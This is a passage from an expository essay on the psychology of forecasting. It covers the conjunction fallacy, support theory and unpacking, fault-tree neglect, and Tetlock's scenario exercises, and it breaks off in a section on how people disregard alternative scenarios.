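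The replication favors Kahneman's side. Chandrashekar and colleagues registered their plan in advance and had more than 250 people in each group, compared with about 96 in Hertwig's experiment. They also left out the other descriptions, yet the unambiguous phrase produced as large an effect as the ambiguous one. The sketch of James produced no effect with either phrase. They suggest this was because James fit the stereotype of an artist less well than Linda fit that of a feminist. On average, people guessed that 36 of 100 people like James were artists and 58 of 100 like Linda were feminists. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, part of a database of replications, classes the outcome as mixed. Asking for frequencies therefore does not reliably prevent the effect, though not every description produces it.

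A more recent preregistered study by Marshall and Meins avoids both the sketch and the ambiguous words. It used a poker chip game in which people had all the numbers they needed to work out the chances. In one round, the single player had a 25% chance of drawing the right color. One member of the two-player team had the same chance and the other had a 75% chance, so the team would succeed about 19% of the time. Even so, 60% of 82 psychology students rated the team more likely to win. Only 37% of the same students made the error on the Linda problem. The sample was small and came from one university, but the result suggests that the error can occur without a misleading description.

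### Informative answers

Another defense of the usual answer is that people value information. If a friend asks what Linda is doing these days, "she's a bank teller and active in the feminist movement" is a better guess than "she's a bank teller". It is less likely to be true but gives more information. Tversky and Kahneman raised this possibility themselves and agreed that the longer answer could be the right one to that question.

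Tversky and Kahneman argued that a preference for informative statements does not fully explain the fallacy. They thought it unlikely that people asked to rank statements by probability would rank them by their value as messages. People also make the error when they estimate percentages and choose bets, where an informative answer has no advantage. A bet on the longer statement, for example, wins no extra money. Tversky and Kahneman did concede that the preference could make the conjunction rule harder to appreciate.

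Another reinterpretation is that people might have judged how likely Linda's background would be if she were a feminist bank teller, instead of how likely she is to be one given her background. The sketch could well be more typical of feminist bank tellers than of bank tellers in general, so the usual answer would be correct. Tversky and Kahneman replied with the Borg forecast, arguing that nobody forecasting a Wimbledon final would ask how likely Borg was to reach it given that he had lost the first set.

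### Noise and evidence

Even if people understand the question, they may not be judging by resemblance. The noise model assumes that people reason according to probability theory but make random mistakes. To judge how likely an event is, they recall similar cases and count how many contain it. Each time, there is a small chance d that they misread a case, either missing the event or seeing it where it did not happen. If P is the true share of cases with the event, the average estimate is

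P(1 − d) + (1 − P)d = (1 − 2d)P + d

The first term covers cases where the event is present and people read the case correctly, and the second covers cases where it is absent but people misread the case. The mistakes push estimates toward 50%, so people tend to overestimate rare events. Suppose an outcome has a true probability of 2%, the outcome together with its cause has a probability of 1%, and d is 5%. The average estimates will be 6.8% for the outcome and 5.9% for the outcome with its cause. These averages are in the right order but so close that many individuals will get the order wrong by chance.

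If people make slightly more mistakes about combinations because these are harder to recall, even the average estimate can be higher for the combination than for the outcome alone. With d at 7% for the combination, its average estimate rises to 7.9%, compared with 6.8% for the outcome alone. This reversal would happen most easily with rare events, which are common in scenarios.

The noise model predicts that conjunction errors will be most frequent when the combination is almost as likely as one of its parts. In probability theory, P(A) + P(B) equals P(A and B) + P(A or B). The model predicts that if people make random mistakes equally often about all four, the mistakes will cancel out and the average difference between the two sides will be zero. In the experiment on Irish weather, the difference was close to zero, even though conjunction errors were common.

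The poker chip game also fits the model. When the single player had a 25% chance, the error rate was 60% if the team had a 19% chance and 31% if the team had a 6% chance. But one member of the 19% team had a 75% chance, so the students may have averaged the teammates' chances.

The Linda problem is harder to explain with the noise model. Tversky and Kahneman rejected the idea that people hold coherent beliefs disturbed by error. In the rating version, the average rating on a nine-point scale was 3.5 for the bank teller and 5.6 for the feminist bank teller, and the two sets of ratings hardly overlapped. Equal amounts of noise would not make 82% of people rate the combination as more likely. The model would need much more noise for the combination than for the bank teller.

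The confirmation model distinguishes how probable a claim is from how strongly the evidence supports it. Evidence supports a claim if it makes the claim more probable. The sketch strongly supports the claim that Linda is a feminist but doesn't support the claim that she owns an umbrella, even if the umbrella claim is more probable. According to this model, people make the error when the evidence supports the added event, so they should make it more often for "bank teller and feminist" than for "bank teller and umbrella owner". The noise model predicts the opposite if umbrella ownership is nearly certain, because adding it to "bank teller" hardly lowers the probability.

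The health survey results are consistent with both the confirmation model and the noise model. The error rate halved when Mr. F.'s heart attack was paired with Mr. G.'s age instead of his own. The confirmation model can explain this because one man's heart attack is no evidence about another man's age. But removing the link between heart attack and age also makes the combination less probable, so the noise model predicts fewer errors too. Molnár, Fiser and Koblinger (2026), in *The conjunction fallacy in perception*, still describe the cognitive roots of the fallacy as unclear, and are studying it with simple visual tasks instead of ambiguous stories.

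If the confirmation model is right, the most misleading details in a scenario are those that recent news seems to support. Under the noise model, readers could overestimate the probability of any long combination of rare events, whether or not the story is convincing.

### What a forecaster learns from a scenario

A further objection to the Istanbul forecasts is that the mention of Poland may have led one group to think of a way a diplomatic break could happen that the other group had not considered. The first group could then give a higher estimate for an invasion of Poland and a break together than the second gave for a break alone, without anyone having reasoned badly.

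This objection does not apply to direct tests such as the Borg forecast. People saw both statements, so they could use anything they learned from the longer one when judging the shorter one, and most still ranked the longer one higher. The possibility of an invasion of Poland was also probably not news to professional analysts in July 1982, when the country had been under martial law for seven months. But people do not always think of a possibility they know about. The scenario may have reminded the analysts of it, and estimates made without the reminder could be too low.

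One result from the Linda problem separates the effect of being reminded of feminism from the rest of the conjunction effect. Tversky and Kahneman asked separate groups to rate one of three statements on a nine-point scale. The average was 3.3 for the statement that Linda is a bank teller, 4.5 for the statement that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 3.9 for the statement that she is a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the movement. The third statement is logically the same as the first, so merely mentioning feminism accounted for about half of the difference between the first two.

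The equivalent in Istanbul would have been a third group that judged a suspension of relations "whether or not Russia invades Poland". A reminder could have explained the whole result if this group's average had been at least 0.47%, the average for the full scenario, but the objection would have failed if it had stayed near 0.14%. Tversky and Kahneman do not report such a group, so the Istanbul figures fit both explanations.

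### Which of the two estimates is wrong

The Istanbul figures also don't show which group was mistaken. One can satisfy the conjunction rule by lowering the 0.47% estimate for the scenario, raising the 0.14% estimate for a suspension alone, or both.

Tversky and Kahneman discuss a similar problem with words. One group of people estimated how many seven-letter words end in "ing", and another estimated how many have "n" as their sixth letter. The first group's estimates were three times as high, even though every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter. For the estimates to be consistent, the ratio of the first to the second must fall by at least a factor of three. But people know that other words also have "n" in that place, such as "present". If "ing" words make up only half of the total, the ratio must fall by a factor of six.

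The estimate for the scenario in Istanbul was about 3.4 times as high as the estimate for a suspension alone. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the chance of a suspension came from cases in which Russia also invaded Poland. The scenario should then be half as likely as a suspension, so the ratio of the two estimates was too high by a factor of about 6.7. The table shows three ways to divide that error.

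| Correct probability of a suspension | Correct probability of the scenario | Error in the 0.14% estimate | Error in the 0.47% estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14% | 0.07% | None | 6.7 times too high |
| 0.47% | 0.24% | 3.4 times too low | 2 times too high |
| 0.94% | 0.47% | 6.7 times too low | None |

Later events hardly help to choose between these rows. In 1983 there was no Russian invasion of Poland and no suspension of US-Soviet diplomatic relations, but that outcome was at least 99% likely in every row. The longer record does not help much either. The United States and the Soviet Union had had diplomatic relations since 1933, and the chance of 49 years without a suspension was about 93% if the yearly probability of one was 0.14%, and still about 63% if it was 0.94%.

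The collaboration between Hertwig and Kahneman suggests that the error may not always be in the detailed estimate. Between the second and third experiments, the average for "bank tellers" fell from 21.4 to 14.3, while the average for "bank tellers and are feminists" rose only from 21.8 to 22.8. The effect appeared mainly because the estimate for the simpler description fell. The two experiments drew participants from different universities, which may have contributed to the change.

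There is therefore no standard discount for a detailed scenario. Dividing the forecasters' 0.47% by 3.4 would only reproduce the other group's 0.14%, which is a correction only if that group was right. Someone who thinks a scenario is 10% likely can instead ask how likely its ending is by any route. If the answer is 6%, at least one of the numbers has to change, but the conjunction rule does not determine which. That depends on other evidence, such as how often similar events have happened and how many other routes lead to the same ending. Sometimes the right correction is to lower the scenario's probability and raise the ending's. A forecaster who lowers both in response to the fallacy could underestimate a real danger.

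## Experiments on imagining and itemizing outcomes

In the conjunction experiments, the added detail changed the event people judged, because a flood caused by an earthquake is a narrower event than a flood. But detail can raise a judged probability even when the event stays the same. Psychologists have produced this effect by asking people to imagine or explain an outcome, and by listing the specific ways it could come about.

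### Imagining and explaining an outcome

In 1977 the psychologists Ross, Lepper and colleagues gave people real case histories of psychiatric patients and asked them to explain why a patient might later have done something specific, such as committing suicide. Explaining an event made people think it was more likely, even when they had known from the start that it was hypothetical.

Explaining an event may make it seem more likely by creating causal links between it and the facts of the case. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) proposed a simpler reason. People often judge how likely an event is by how easily it comes to mind, a shortcut called the availability heuristic, and imagining an event once makes it easier to picture again. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald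 Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning then gave him a better chance than those who imagined Ford winning did. Asking some students to explain the victory as well made no further difference, though students who only imagined it may well have thought of reasons for it without being asked.

Carroll's second experiment showed a limit to the effect. Carroll asked 93 undergraduates to imagine either a good or a bad season for the previous year's champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, a prestigious end-of-season match, but they did not predict a better win-loss record. Perhaps an invitation is easier to picture than a record, but the experiment did not test this.

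Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed studies of this kind and concluded that people who explain or imagine a possibility become more confident that it is true. Koehler's account is that both tasks require people to assume temporarily that the possibility is true and then judge how well it fits the evidence. Someone asked to explain a Carter victory looks for facts that agree with it, such as anger at the previous administration, and pays less attention to facts that favor Ford. When that person later estimates Carter's chances, the facts favoring Carter are still easier to recall.

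On this account, any task that makes people treat a possibility as true should have the same effect. Reading a scenario seems to be such a task, because readers have to accept its events temporarily to follow the story. The mistake would also resemble the one Tversky and Kahneman suspected in the Poland forecasts, where people may have overestimated the chance that both events would happen because they were influenced by the chance of a diplomatic break after an invasion.

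Later writers treat the general result as well established. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) describe a pervasive tendency to see a future event as more likely merely because someone has specified it. Tešić and Hahn write that research has consistently found that providing an explanation for an event increases confidence in it, and that people find simple explanations easier to believe. Their summary covers explanations people receive as well as ones they produce, so it is more relevant to readers of scenarios than Carroll's experiments are.

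Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (2012), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, a reprint of a 1985 article, first describe earlier work in which imagining had raised expectations. People who imagined winning a contest or being arrested came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them, and homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe. To test events that are hard to imagine, Sherman and colleagues told students about a disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some students were told of familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others of symptoms that were harder to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Imagining the disease with familiar symptoms made students think they were more likely to catch it, while trying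 to imagine the other made them think they were less likely to. They seem to have taken the difficulty of imagining the disease as a sign that they probably wouldn't catch it.

*Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, a 2004 article, reports that ease of imagining had a similar effect on mock jurors. The jurors read about a murder case in which the defendant's DNA matched evidence from the crime, and the defendant claimed the match was a coincidence. They gave this claim more weight when the description made it easy to imagine other people whose DNA would also match. Imagining such people could sometimes prevent an error, since a juror who could not picture another match might wrongly treat a small chance as no chance.

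These results suggest that a scenario's effect depends on how easily readers can follow it. Participants in most of these studies had to imagine the outcome themselves, and could fail. A scenario writer does much of the imagining for readers by supplying the people, the places and the order of events. A skilled writer could therefore make an outcome seem likely to readers who would have struggled to picture it alone. But a story that is hard to believe at every step might make its ending seem less likely than if the ending were simply stated.

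### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, set out a formal account of why the description of an event affects its judged probability. In standard probability theory, two descriptions of the same event must have the same probability. Support theory attaches probabilities to descriptions instead, so that "a flood" and "a flood from an earthquake, a hurricane or any other cause" can receive different ones. Each description has some support, a number for how strong the evidence in its favor seems to the person judging. If exactly one of A and B must be true, the judged probability of A is its share of the total support:

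P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

In the formula, A is the focal hypothesis, whose probability the person has to judge, and B is the alternative. The terms s(A) and s(B) are the support for each. The judged probability depends only on the ratio of s(A) to s(B), so doubling both doesn't change it.

The theory's other main assumption concerns unpacking, which means replacing a general outcome with a list of the specific ways it could come about. Suppose A consists of two cases, A₁ and A₂, that cannot both happen. Then

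s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Under the first inequality, an outcome has at least as much support when its description lists the cases as when it does not. Under the second, the support for the cases judged separately adds up to at least as much as the support for the description that lists them. Two likely reasons for the first inequality are that the list reminds people of cases they would not have thought of and that it draws their attention to cases they knew about but would have given little weight. Brenner and Koehler later extended the theory by treating total support as a sum of contributions from the separate cases.

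In an invented example, a forecaster judges whether a coalition government will fall this year. The evidence for a fall has a support of 20 and the evidence for survival has a support of 80, so the judged probability of a fall is 20%. The forecaster then reads a version of the question that asks whether the government will fall because a partner leaves the coalition, because of a corruption scandal, or for any other reason. This is the same event, but the list raises its support to 30. A list of ways to survive would also raise the support for survival, say from 80 to 100.

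| What the question itemizes | Support for a fall | Support for survival | Judged probability of a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither outcome | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| The ways to fall | 30 | 80 | 27% |
| The ways to survive | 20 | 100 | 17% |
| Both | 30 | 100 | 23% |

The estimate ranges from 17% to 27%, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about the government. Most scenarios resemble the second row because they contain a detailed account of how something happens and little about the many ways it might not. Itemizing both sides brings the estimate closer to the original 20%, but not all the way, because the list of ways to fall increased support by half and the other list by only a quarter.

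The theory also predicts subadditivity, meaning that the judged probabilities of the parts add up to more than that of the whole. Suppose three candidates are equally strong, and each has a support of 10 when a question names them. Suppose also that "one of the other two" has a support of only 15, rather than 20, because it names nobody. Each candidate's judged chance of winning is then 10 / (10 + 15), or 40%, and the three chances add up to 120%. With only two candidates, the alternative to one is the other, so the formula makes their chances add up to exactly 100%.

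The excess grows with the number of candidates. If there are six, and "one of the other five" has a support of 37.5 instead of 50, each candidate's judged chance is about 21% and the total is 126%. Someone who judges a long list of possible futures one at a time could reach a total far above 100%, even if each number looks modest.

Tversky and Koehler tested these predictions with questions about causes of death. On average, students put the chance that a death was from natural causes at 58%, but the average estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%. The average for unnatural causes was 32%, but the averages for accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes added up to 53%. About 92% of deaths in the United States at the time were from natural causes, so itemizing made the estimate for natural causes more accurate and the estimate for unnatural causes less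 accurate.

When an experimenter names a cause of death, such as homicide, people may take this as a hint that it is common. To rule out this effect, Tversky and Koehler asked people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate what percentage of married couples had that many children. People could see that the number was chosen by chance, so they had no reason to infer anything from it about what the experimenter believed. The average percentages for the different numbers of children still added up to more than 100%.

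The excess was smaller when people estimated frequencies than when they estimated probabilities. Counting cases also reduced conjunction errors, but it didn't reliably eliminate the problem in either type of experiment. The excess was larger when people had evidence compatible with the possibilities they were judging. For example, a recent run of bad news could support several scenarios, and a reader who judges each scenario separately may count the same news in favor of all of them.

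### Unpacking compared with adding an event

In both unpacking and the conjunction fallacy, a longer description seems more probable. Unpacking joins the details with "or", so the list covers the same event as the general description, whereas a conjunction joins them with "and", so each detail excludes some of the ways the event could happen.

| | Adding an event | Unpacking |
|---|---|---|
| Example | An earthquake happens and causes a deadly flood | A deadly flood happens because of an earthquake, a hurricane, a failed dam or anything else |
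| True probability, compared with "a deadly flood" | Lower, or at most equal | Equal |
| Judged probability in many experiments | Higher | Higher |

A person who assigns different probabilities to the packed and unpacked descriptions of a flood is inconsistent, as in a conjunction error, but the higher probability may be the accurate one because the longer description is no less likely to be true. For example, an analyst who had forgotten about dams should raise the flood estimate after reading a list that includes them. The higher estimate is a mistake only if the list causes the analyst to give the listed cases too much weight.

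A detailed scenario can have both effects. The story of an invasion of Poland adds an event to the diplomatic break, but it also partly unpacks the break by naming one possible cause. Readers who then judge the chance of a break from any cause may raise that estimate too. This second effect does not violate the conjunction rule, so a test for conjunction errors alone would not detect it.

### Causes missing from a fault tree

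Conversely, people underrate possibilities that a list leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed this in 1978 with fault trees, diagrams that engineers use to break a failure down into its possible causes. Their tree for a car that fails to start had six named branches, including the battery, the fuel system, the ignition system and vandalism, and a seventh for all other problems. Each branch listed more specific faults. One group saw the full tree and estimated how often each branch caused the failure. Other groups saw trees without three of the named branches.

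The causes on the missing branches still existed, so they belonged under "all other problems". If people had noticed what was missing, their estimate for that branch should have grown by the total that the first group had given the three missing branches. It did not grow by that amount, as the table shows.

| Tree | Average share for "all other problems" | Share it should have had, given the first group's estimates |
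|---|---|---|
| Full tree | 8% | 8% |
| Starting system, ignition and vandalism removed | 14% | 47% |
| Battery, fuel system and other engine problems removed | 23% | 61% |

People who saw the third tree had probably all heard of flat batteries and empty fuel tanks. They still gave "all other problems" less than half of the share it should have had, and spread most of the rest over the branches they could see. Professional mechanics with an average of 15 years' experience did the same. They gave 22% to causes outside the battery, the fuel system and the engine when the tree grouped those causes into a single category, and a total of 44% when it listed them separately. Lack of knowledge cannot explain this difference, which Tversky and Koehler cite as evidence for support theory.

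In this task, the number of separate branches that people had to judge in a tree mattered more than the amount of detail under each. When the experimenters presented one branch as two, people thought its causes were more important. Adding detail without changing the number of branches had only a small effect on people's estimates.

A fault tree covers a failure that has already happened, so the shares of all the causes must total 100% and people only had to divide them up, whereas readers of a scenario don't have to give it a share of anything. But the tendency to neglect what is not on the page seems likely to carry over to scenarios, because a scenario describes one of many possible futures and the others are in the same position as "all other problems" in the fault tree.

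### Lists that lower an estimate

Support theory predicts that unpacking will never lower an estimate, but later experiments contradicted this. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) varied whether the listed cases were typical of the general category. For example, they compared estimates of the probability that a person would die of disease with estimates of the probability of dying of pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease. The two descriptions cover the same deaths, but people gave the second a lower probability. Listing more typical diseases, such as heart disease, cancer and stroke, did not lower the estimate.

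They proposed that people interpret a general word through its typical examples. "Disease" makes people think of heart attacks and cancer, which kill many people. The list draws their attention to less common causes of death, and the words "any other disease" are not enough to remind them of the common ones. The listed version therefore receives less support, which violates the first inequality of support theory.

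Carlson and Yates (1989), in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, had already found that people very often judged "A or B" less likely than one of the two events alone, though it must be at least as likely. Reading "A or B" as excluding cases where both happen did not explain these errors. Carlson and Yates argue that the errors fit a process like averaging. If A is likely and B is unlikely, the average of their probabilities is lower than the probability of A. Since averaging may also explain some conjunction errors, people may respond in much the same way to "and" and "or". Whether an extra detail raises or lowers the estimate would then depend on how likely the detail seems by itself.

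The theory's other predictions also have exceptions. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues ran experiments on cases with only two possibilities, where the formula requires the two judged probabilities to total 100%. Some totals were above 100% and others were below. The formula therefore describes many judgments well but not all, and nobody could use it to calculate how much a particular scenario will raise a reader's estimate.

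These exceptions suggest that itemizing is most likely to inflate a forecast when the listed cases are easy to imagine and good examples of the outcome, but not ones that people would have thought of anyway. A list of strange cases may lower the forecast instead. For example, a scenario that lists bizarre causes of an economic crisis could leave readers less worried about a crisis than before.

### Experts and the Cuban missile crisis

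Most participants in these experiments were students, who had little at stake and often knew little about the topic. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, asked professional observers of world politics whether historical events could easily have turned out differently. A covering law is a general principle meant to explain why history went as it did, such as the principle that nuclear deterrence keeps great powers from fighting. Experts who were strongly committed to such a law and preferred definite explanations were more likely to deny that an outcome had been a close call.

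Tetlock and Lebow then tested whether imagining alternatives would change the experts' minds, with 76 experts in the first experiment. Their main case was the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Many experts surprised themselves when they were encouraged to work through the consequences of a particular "what if". Their theories did not fully determine what they thought possible, which is the benefit people hope to get from scenarios.

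In the unpacking task, experts judged how likely a peaceful end to the crisis had been at successive points during those two weeks, and how likely the more violent endings had been. Some judged all the violent endings together, while others judged them in separate groups, according to whether the fighting would have stayed in the Caribbean, whether it would have killed more than 100 people, and whether either side would have used nuclear weapons.

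The crisis had to end either peacefully or violently, so at any moment the two probabilities should have totaled 100%. The experts' total was only slightly above 100% when they judged the violent endings together, but well above it when they judged them in separate groups. The experts who were most open to alternative histories were the most prone to this error. Tetlock and Lebow conclude that the more effort experts put into exploring such alternatives, the more they risk giving "too much subjective probability to too many scenarios".

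Nobody can check how likely war was in October 1962, so the experiment can't show whether itemizing made the estimates less accurate. Historians may have underestimated the danger before they saw the list because they had stopped thinking about the ways the crisis could have gone wrong. But a total well above 100% is wrong however likely war was, and unlike most evidence on forecasts, this result doesn't depend on how events turned out.

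### Scenario exercises on Canada and Japan

Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes exercises that applied the same idea to the future, as part of a study of political forecasting that ran for almost 20 years. Experts usually rated three possible outcomes of a question from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10 (Collins, *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*). Tetlock divided the experts into two types, using terms from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" apply one big idea to everything, while "foxes" combine many smaller ideas and are more willing to doubt themselves. Foxes were better forecasters, partly because they learned more from mistakes. When events surprised them, foxes changed their beliefs by 59% of the amount that probability theory required, and hedgehogs by only 19%.

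Scenario consultants claim that their methods make people more like foxes. Someone who is certain of one future has to consider several others and what might cause them, which should make the person less certain of the original forecast and so reduce overconfidence. Tetlock tested this with some of the experts, using questions about whether Canada would break up and what would happen to the Japanese economy.

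In the Canadian exercise, the experts first judged the basic question. Their probabilities added up to 100% on average, as they should. They then judged the same question divided into many narrower futures, which combined election results for the separatist party, the outcome of a referendum in Quebec, economic downturns and the degree of hostility between the two sides. Collins reports that these probabilities added up to an average of 158%, and to 209% among foxes.

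In a 2006 Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan gives the same average and adds that foxes who specialized in the topic were the most affected. LeCompte's *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of the book, reports the same pattern in more general terms. Imagining a scenario increased its perceived likelihood more for experts than for people outside their field, more for foxes than for hedgehogs, more when the scenario involved change than when it continued the status quo, and more when it was more detailed.

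This last finding contrasts with the fault-tree results, where extra detail within a branch had little effect. But the tasks were very different, because the Canadian scenarios linked events in a causal order, as the invasion of Poland did in the Istanbul forecasts, while the fault trees simply listed faults, such as those in an ignition system. In a passage Caplan quotes, Tetlock describes how vivid images and plausible plots make it "increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus".

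Specialists may have been more vulnerable because they could more easily imagine how a scenario might happen. An expert on Quebec can readily think of reasons why an election might lead to a referendum and a referendum to a breakup, while a non-expert would struggle to. Foxes were also more willing to take each path seriously. The exercise was meant to reduce hedgehogs' overconfidence, but it had the least effect on them. According to *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, an Overcoming Bias blog post about the book, hedgehogs tended to dismiss scenarios that did not fit their theories, so their forecasts changed little.

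The method went wrong because the experts raised the probability of each future they considered without lowering the others enough. Considering a future that a person had neglected should raise its probability and lower the probabilities of the others by the same total amount. But while the experts were thinking about one future, they had reasons for it in mind and paid less attention to the competing ones. They did the same with the next future, so each one gained probability and the total grew as the list got longer.

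### Why rescaling did not repair the forecasts

When the probabilities add up to 158%, consultants ask people at the end of the exercise to adjust them so that they total 100%. This makes the forecast coherent but does not undo the effect of the list. In another invented example, an expert starts out thinking there is a 25% chance that Canada will break up and a 75% chance that it will stay together. The exercise then describes five ways it could break up and three ways it could stay together. The expert gives each path to a breakup 12%, for a total of 60%, and gives the three paths to unity 50%, 30% and 20%, for a total of 100%. If all eight numbers are scaled down proportionally from 160% to 100%, the chance of a breakup is 37.5%, still higher than the expert's initial 25%.

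To bring the total down to 100%, the expert divides every number by 1.6. The chance of a breakup becomes 37.5% and the chance of unity 62.5%. The numbers are now consistent, but the estimate for a breakup has risen by half. If the expert learned nothing new, the increase came from how the possibilities were divided up. With three paths to a breakup and five to unity, the estimate might have fallen instead.

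The experts behaved similarly. LeCompte reports that when hedgehogs had to face their inconsistent numbers, they tended to return to their earlier forecasts, while foxes moved toward the proportions they had reached during the exercise. Collins writes that after this adjustment, the foxes' forecasts were no more accurate than the hedgehogs'. According to Caplan, the exercises had led people to raise their probabilities for events that did not happen.

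The evidence that the exercises reduced accuracy is weaker than the evidence that they produced inconsistent numbers. LeCompte calls the evidence on accuracy limited, and it comes from two topics with only one outcome each. Canada did not break up, but in October 1995 Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty by only 50.6% to 49.4%. A forecaster who had raised the chance of secession a few years earlier would have scored worse than one who had dismissed it, yet may have understood the situation better. Still, scenarios usually describe change, and the experts in Tetlock's wider study already tended to overestimate the probability of change. An exercise that inflates the probability of such scenarios would add to that error.

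The exercises had one clear benefit when they concerned the past. LeCompte reports that experts remembered their old forecasts as more accurate than they had been, and that imagining other ways events might have gone partly corrected these memories. Tetlock therefore did not reject imagination altogether. The training for a later forecasting tournament taught people to consider more possible futures while checking that their probabilities did not add up to more than 100%.

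That check is possible only when someone has written down a probability for every branch. Tetlock could find the extra 58% because the experts on Canada had done so. A reader of a single published scenario usually has one impression of how likely it is and no list of the alternatives, so they can't add up the probabilities to find out whether that impression is too high.

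## Studies comparing one scenario with several

Scenario planners usually write several scenarios, partly to keep people from becoming too sure of any one future. Tetlock's exercises on Canada and Japan gave a reason to doubt that this works, since the experts considered many futures and gave them probabilities that added up to far more than 100%. But planners often don't ask for the probability of each scenario. They hope that people will become less certain of their forecasts and choose plans that would still work if something unexpected happened, so most experiments on multiple scenarios have measured confidence, forecasts and choices.

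### Wider ranges and higher confidence

People who become less certain of a forecast should give a wider range around it. Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple scenario development*, tested whether working with scenarios leads people to widen their ranges. MBA students picked strategic issues and forecast related quantities, such as a profit margin or a market share. For each quantity, they gave a range that they thought had a 90% chance of containing the true figure. They gave wider ranges after working with scenarios.

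Schoemaker also ran two experiments on whether people's beliefs were consistent with one another, as the conjunction rule requires. Schoemaker concluded that scenario planning seems to help by using one set of biases, such as conjunction fallacies, to counteract another, such as overconfidence. A detailed story about a price war, like the vivid account of oil at $200, could widen a manager's overly narrow range while making the price war seem too likely.

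These two errors don't always cancel out, because a vivid story could also widen a range that was already wide enough. *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* (Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues, 2000) lists Schoemaker's study among those in which alternative scenarios had no effect on forecast accuracy.

In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) asked 186 psychology undergraduates to forecast quantities such as Chicago's murder rate and the world's population over the next fifty years. Before forecasting, the students read one scenario, two scenarios or none about how the quantity might change. Reading a scenario made students more confident in their forecasts, and those who read conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read only one.

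Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) report in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* that a 1987 study by Schnaars and Topol had a similar result. People who received optimistic, pessimistic and middle scenarios became more confident in their sales forecasts, but their forecasts were no more accurate.

Kuhn and Sniezek measured confidence and ranges separately, and the number and type of scenarios did affect the ranges. The two measures can differ because a range describes how much a quantity might vary, while a confidence rating may describe how well people think they understand it. In *Analytic Confidence*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) similarly distinguish the precision of an estimate from an analyst's belief that it has a sound basis. For example, someone who has tossed a coin thousands of times can be very confident that the chance of heads is 50% and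 still be unable to predict the next toss.

For example, a student might first predict 500 to 700 murders in a year. After reading one scenario about an economic boom and another about a gang war, the student might widen the range to between 400 and 900 and also feel more confident, having learned what could drive the number up or down. These two changes are consistent, but the extra confidence may still be unjustified, because a hypothetical story about a gang war is not evidence about future murders.

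Confidence can't vary independently of range width if the experimenter asks for the chance that the true figure will fall within a set distance of the forecast. Suppose a forecaster's uncertainty about the number of murders follows a bell curve centered on the forecast, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 50. The chance that the true number is within 25 of the forecast is then about 38%. If the forecaster doubles the standard deviation to 100, that chance should fall to about 20%.

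Schoemaker's result concerns ranges and Kuhn and Sniezek's main result concerns confidence ratings, so the two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Phadnis and colleagues, who treat them as contradictory, suggest two other reasons they differ. Schoemaker had no control group, so the students may have widened their ranges only because they had more time to think, or because they guessed the exercise was meant to make them less certain. The MBA students were also more familiar with their task than the undergraduates were with theirs.

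Newby-Clark and colleagues also noticed that confidence rose in the research when experimenters gave people scenarios to read, but fell when people had to write their own. People may find their own alternatives more plausible and more relevant to their concerns. Readers of a published scenario are in the same position as the people whose confidence rose, because someone else wrote it.

### Causal detail and the wording of the question

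If readers followed the chain rule, a story with more causes would leave them less certain how it would end. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, with 264 graduates recruited online. Participants studied diagrams of causes that could lead to high or low values of two quantities, monthly COVID-19 deaths in England and the median UK house price. The diagrams for one quantity were simple, while those for the other had more causes and more links between them. Participants then gave a high and a low value for each quantity. The researchers asked one group for "probable" values, another for "plausible" values and a third for "surprising" values.

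The table shows the average gap between the high and low house prices that people gave for August 2022. The actual median price a year earlier was about £264,000.

| Word in the question | Simple diagrams | Complex diagrams |
|---|---|---|
| "Probable" | £66,000 | £85,000 |
| "Plausible" | £100,000 | £83,000 |
| "Surprising" | £174,000 | £213,000 |

Derbyshire and colleagues predicted that complex diagrams would widen the ranges, because more causes mean more ways for the outcome to vary. They found no significant effect of complexity for either quantity, even though participants recognized which diagrams were more complex. The word "surprising" widened the ranges for both. "Plausible" produced somewhat wider ranges than "probable" for house prices, but not significantly wider ones for deaths. This weakens the case of planners who prefer plausibility to probability because they believe it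 frees people to consider more extreme futures.

The wider ranges may not have been better calibrated, since a "surprising" range has no stated chance of containing the true figure. All participants saw both a high and a low diagram, so the experiment can't show whether two scenarios widen ranges more than one does.

### Scenarios that people disregard

A second scenario can moderate a forecast only if people take it seriously. In an experiment by Newby-Clark and colleagues, 81 undergraduates each wrote a best-case, worst-case or realistic account of how they would complete a school assignment, then predicted when they would actually finish.

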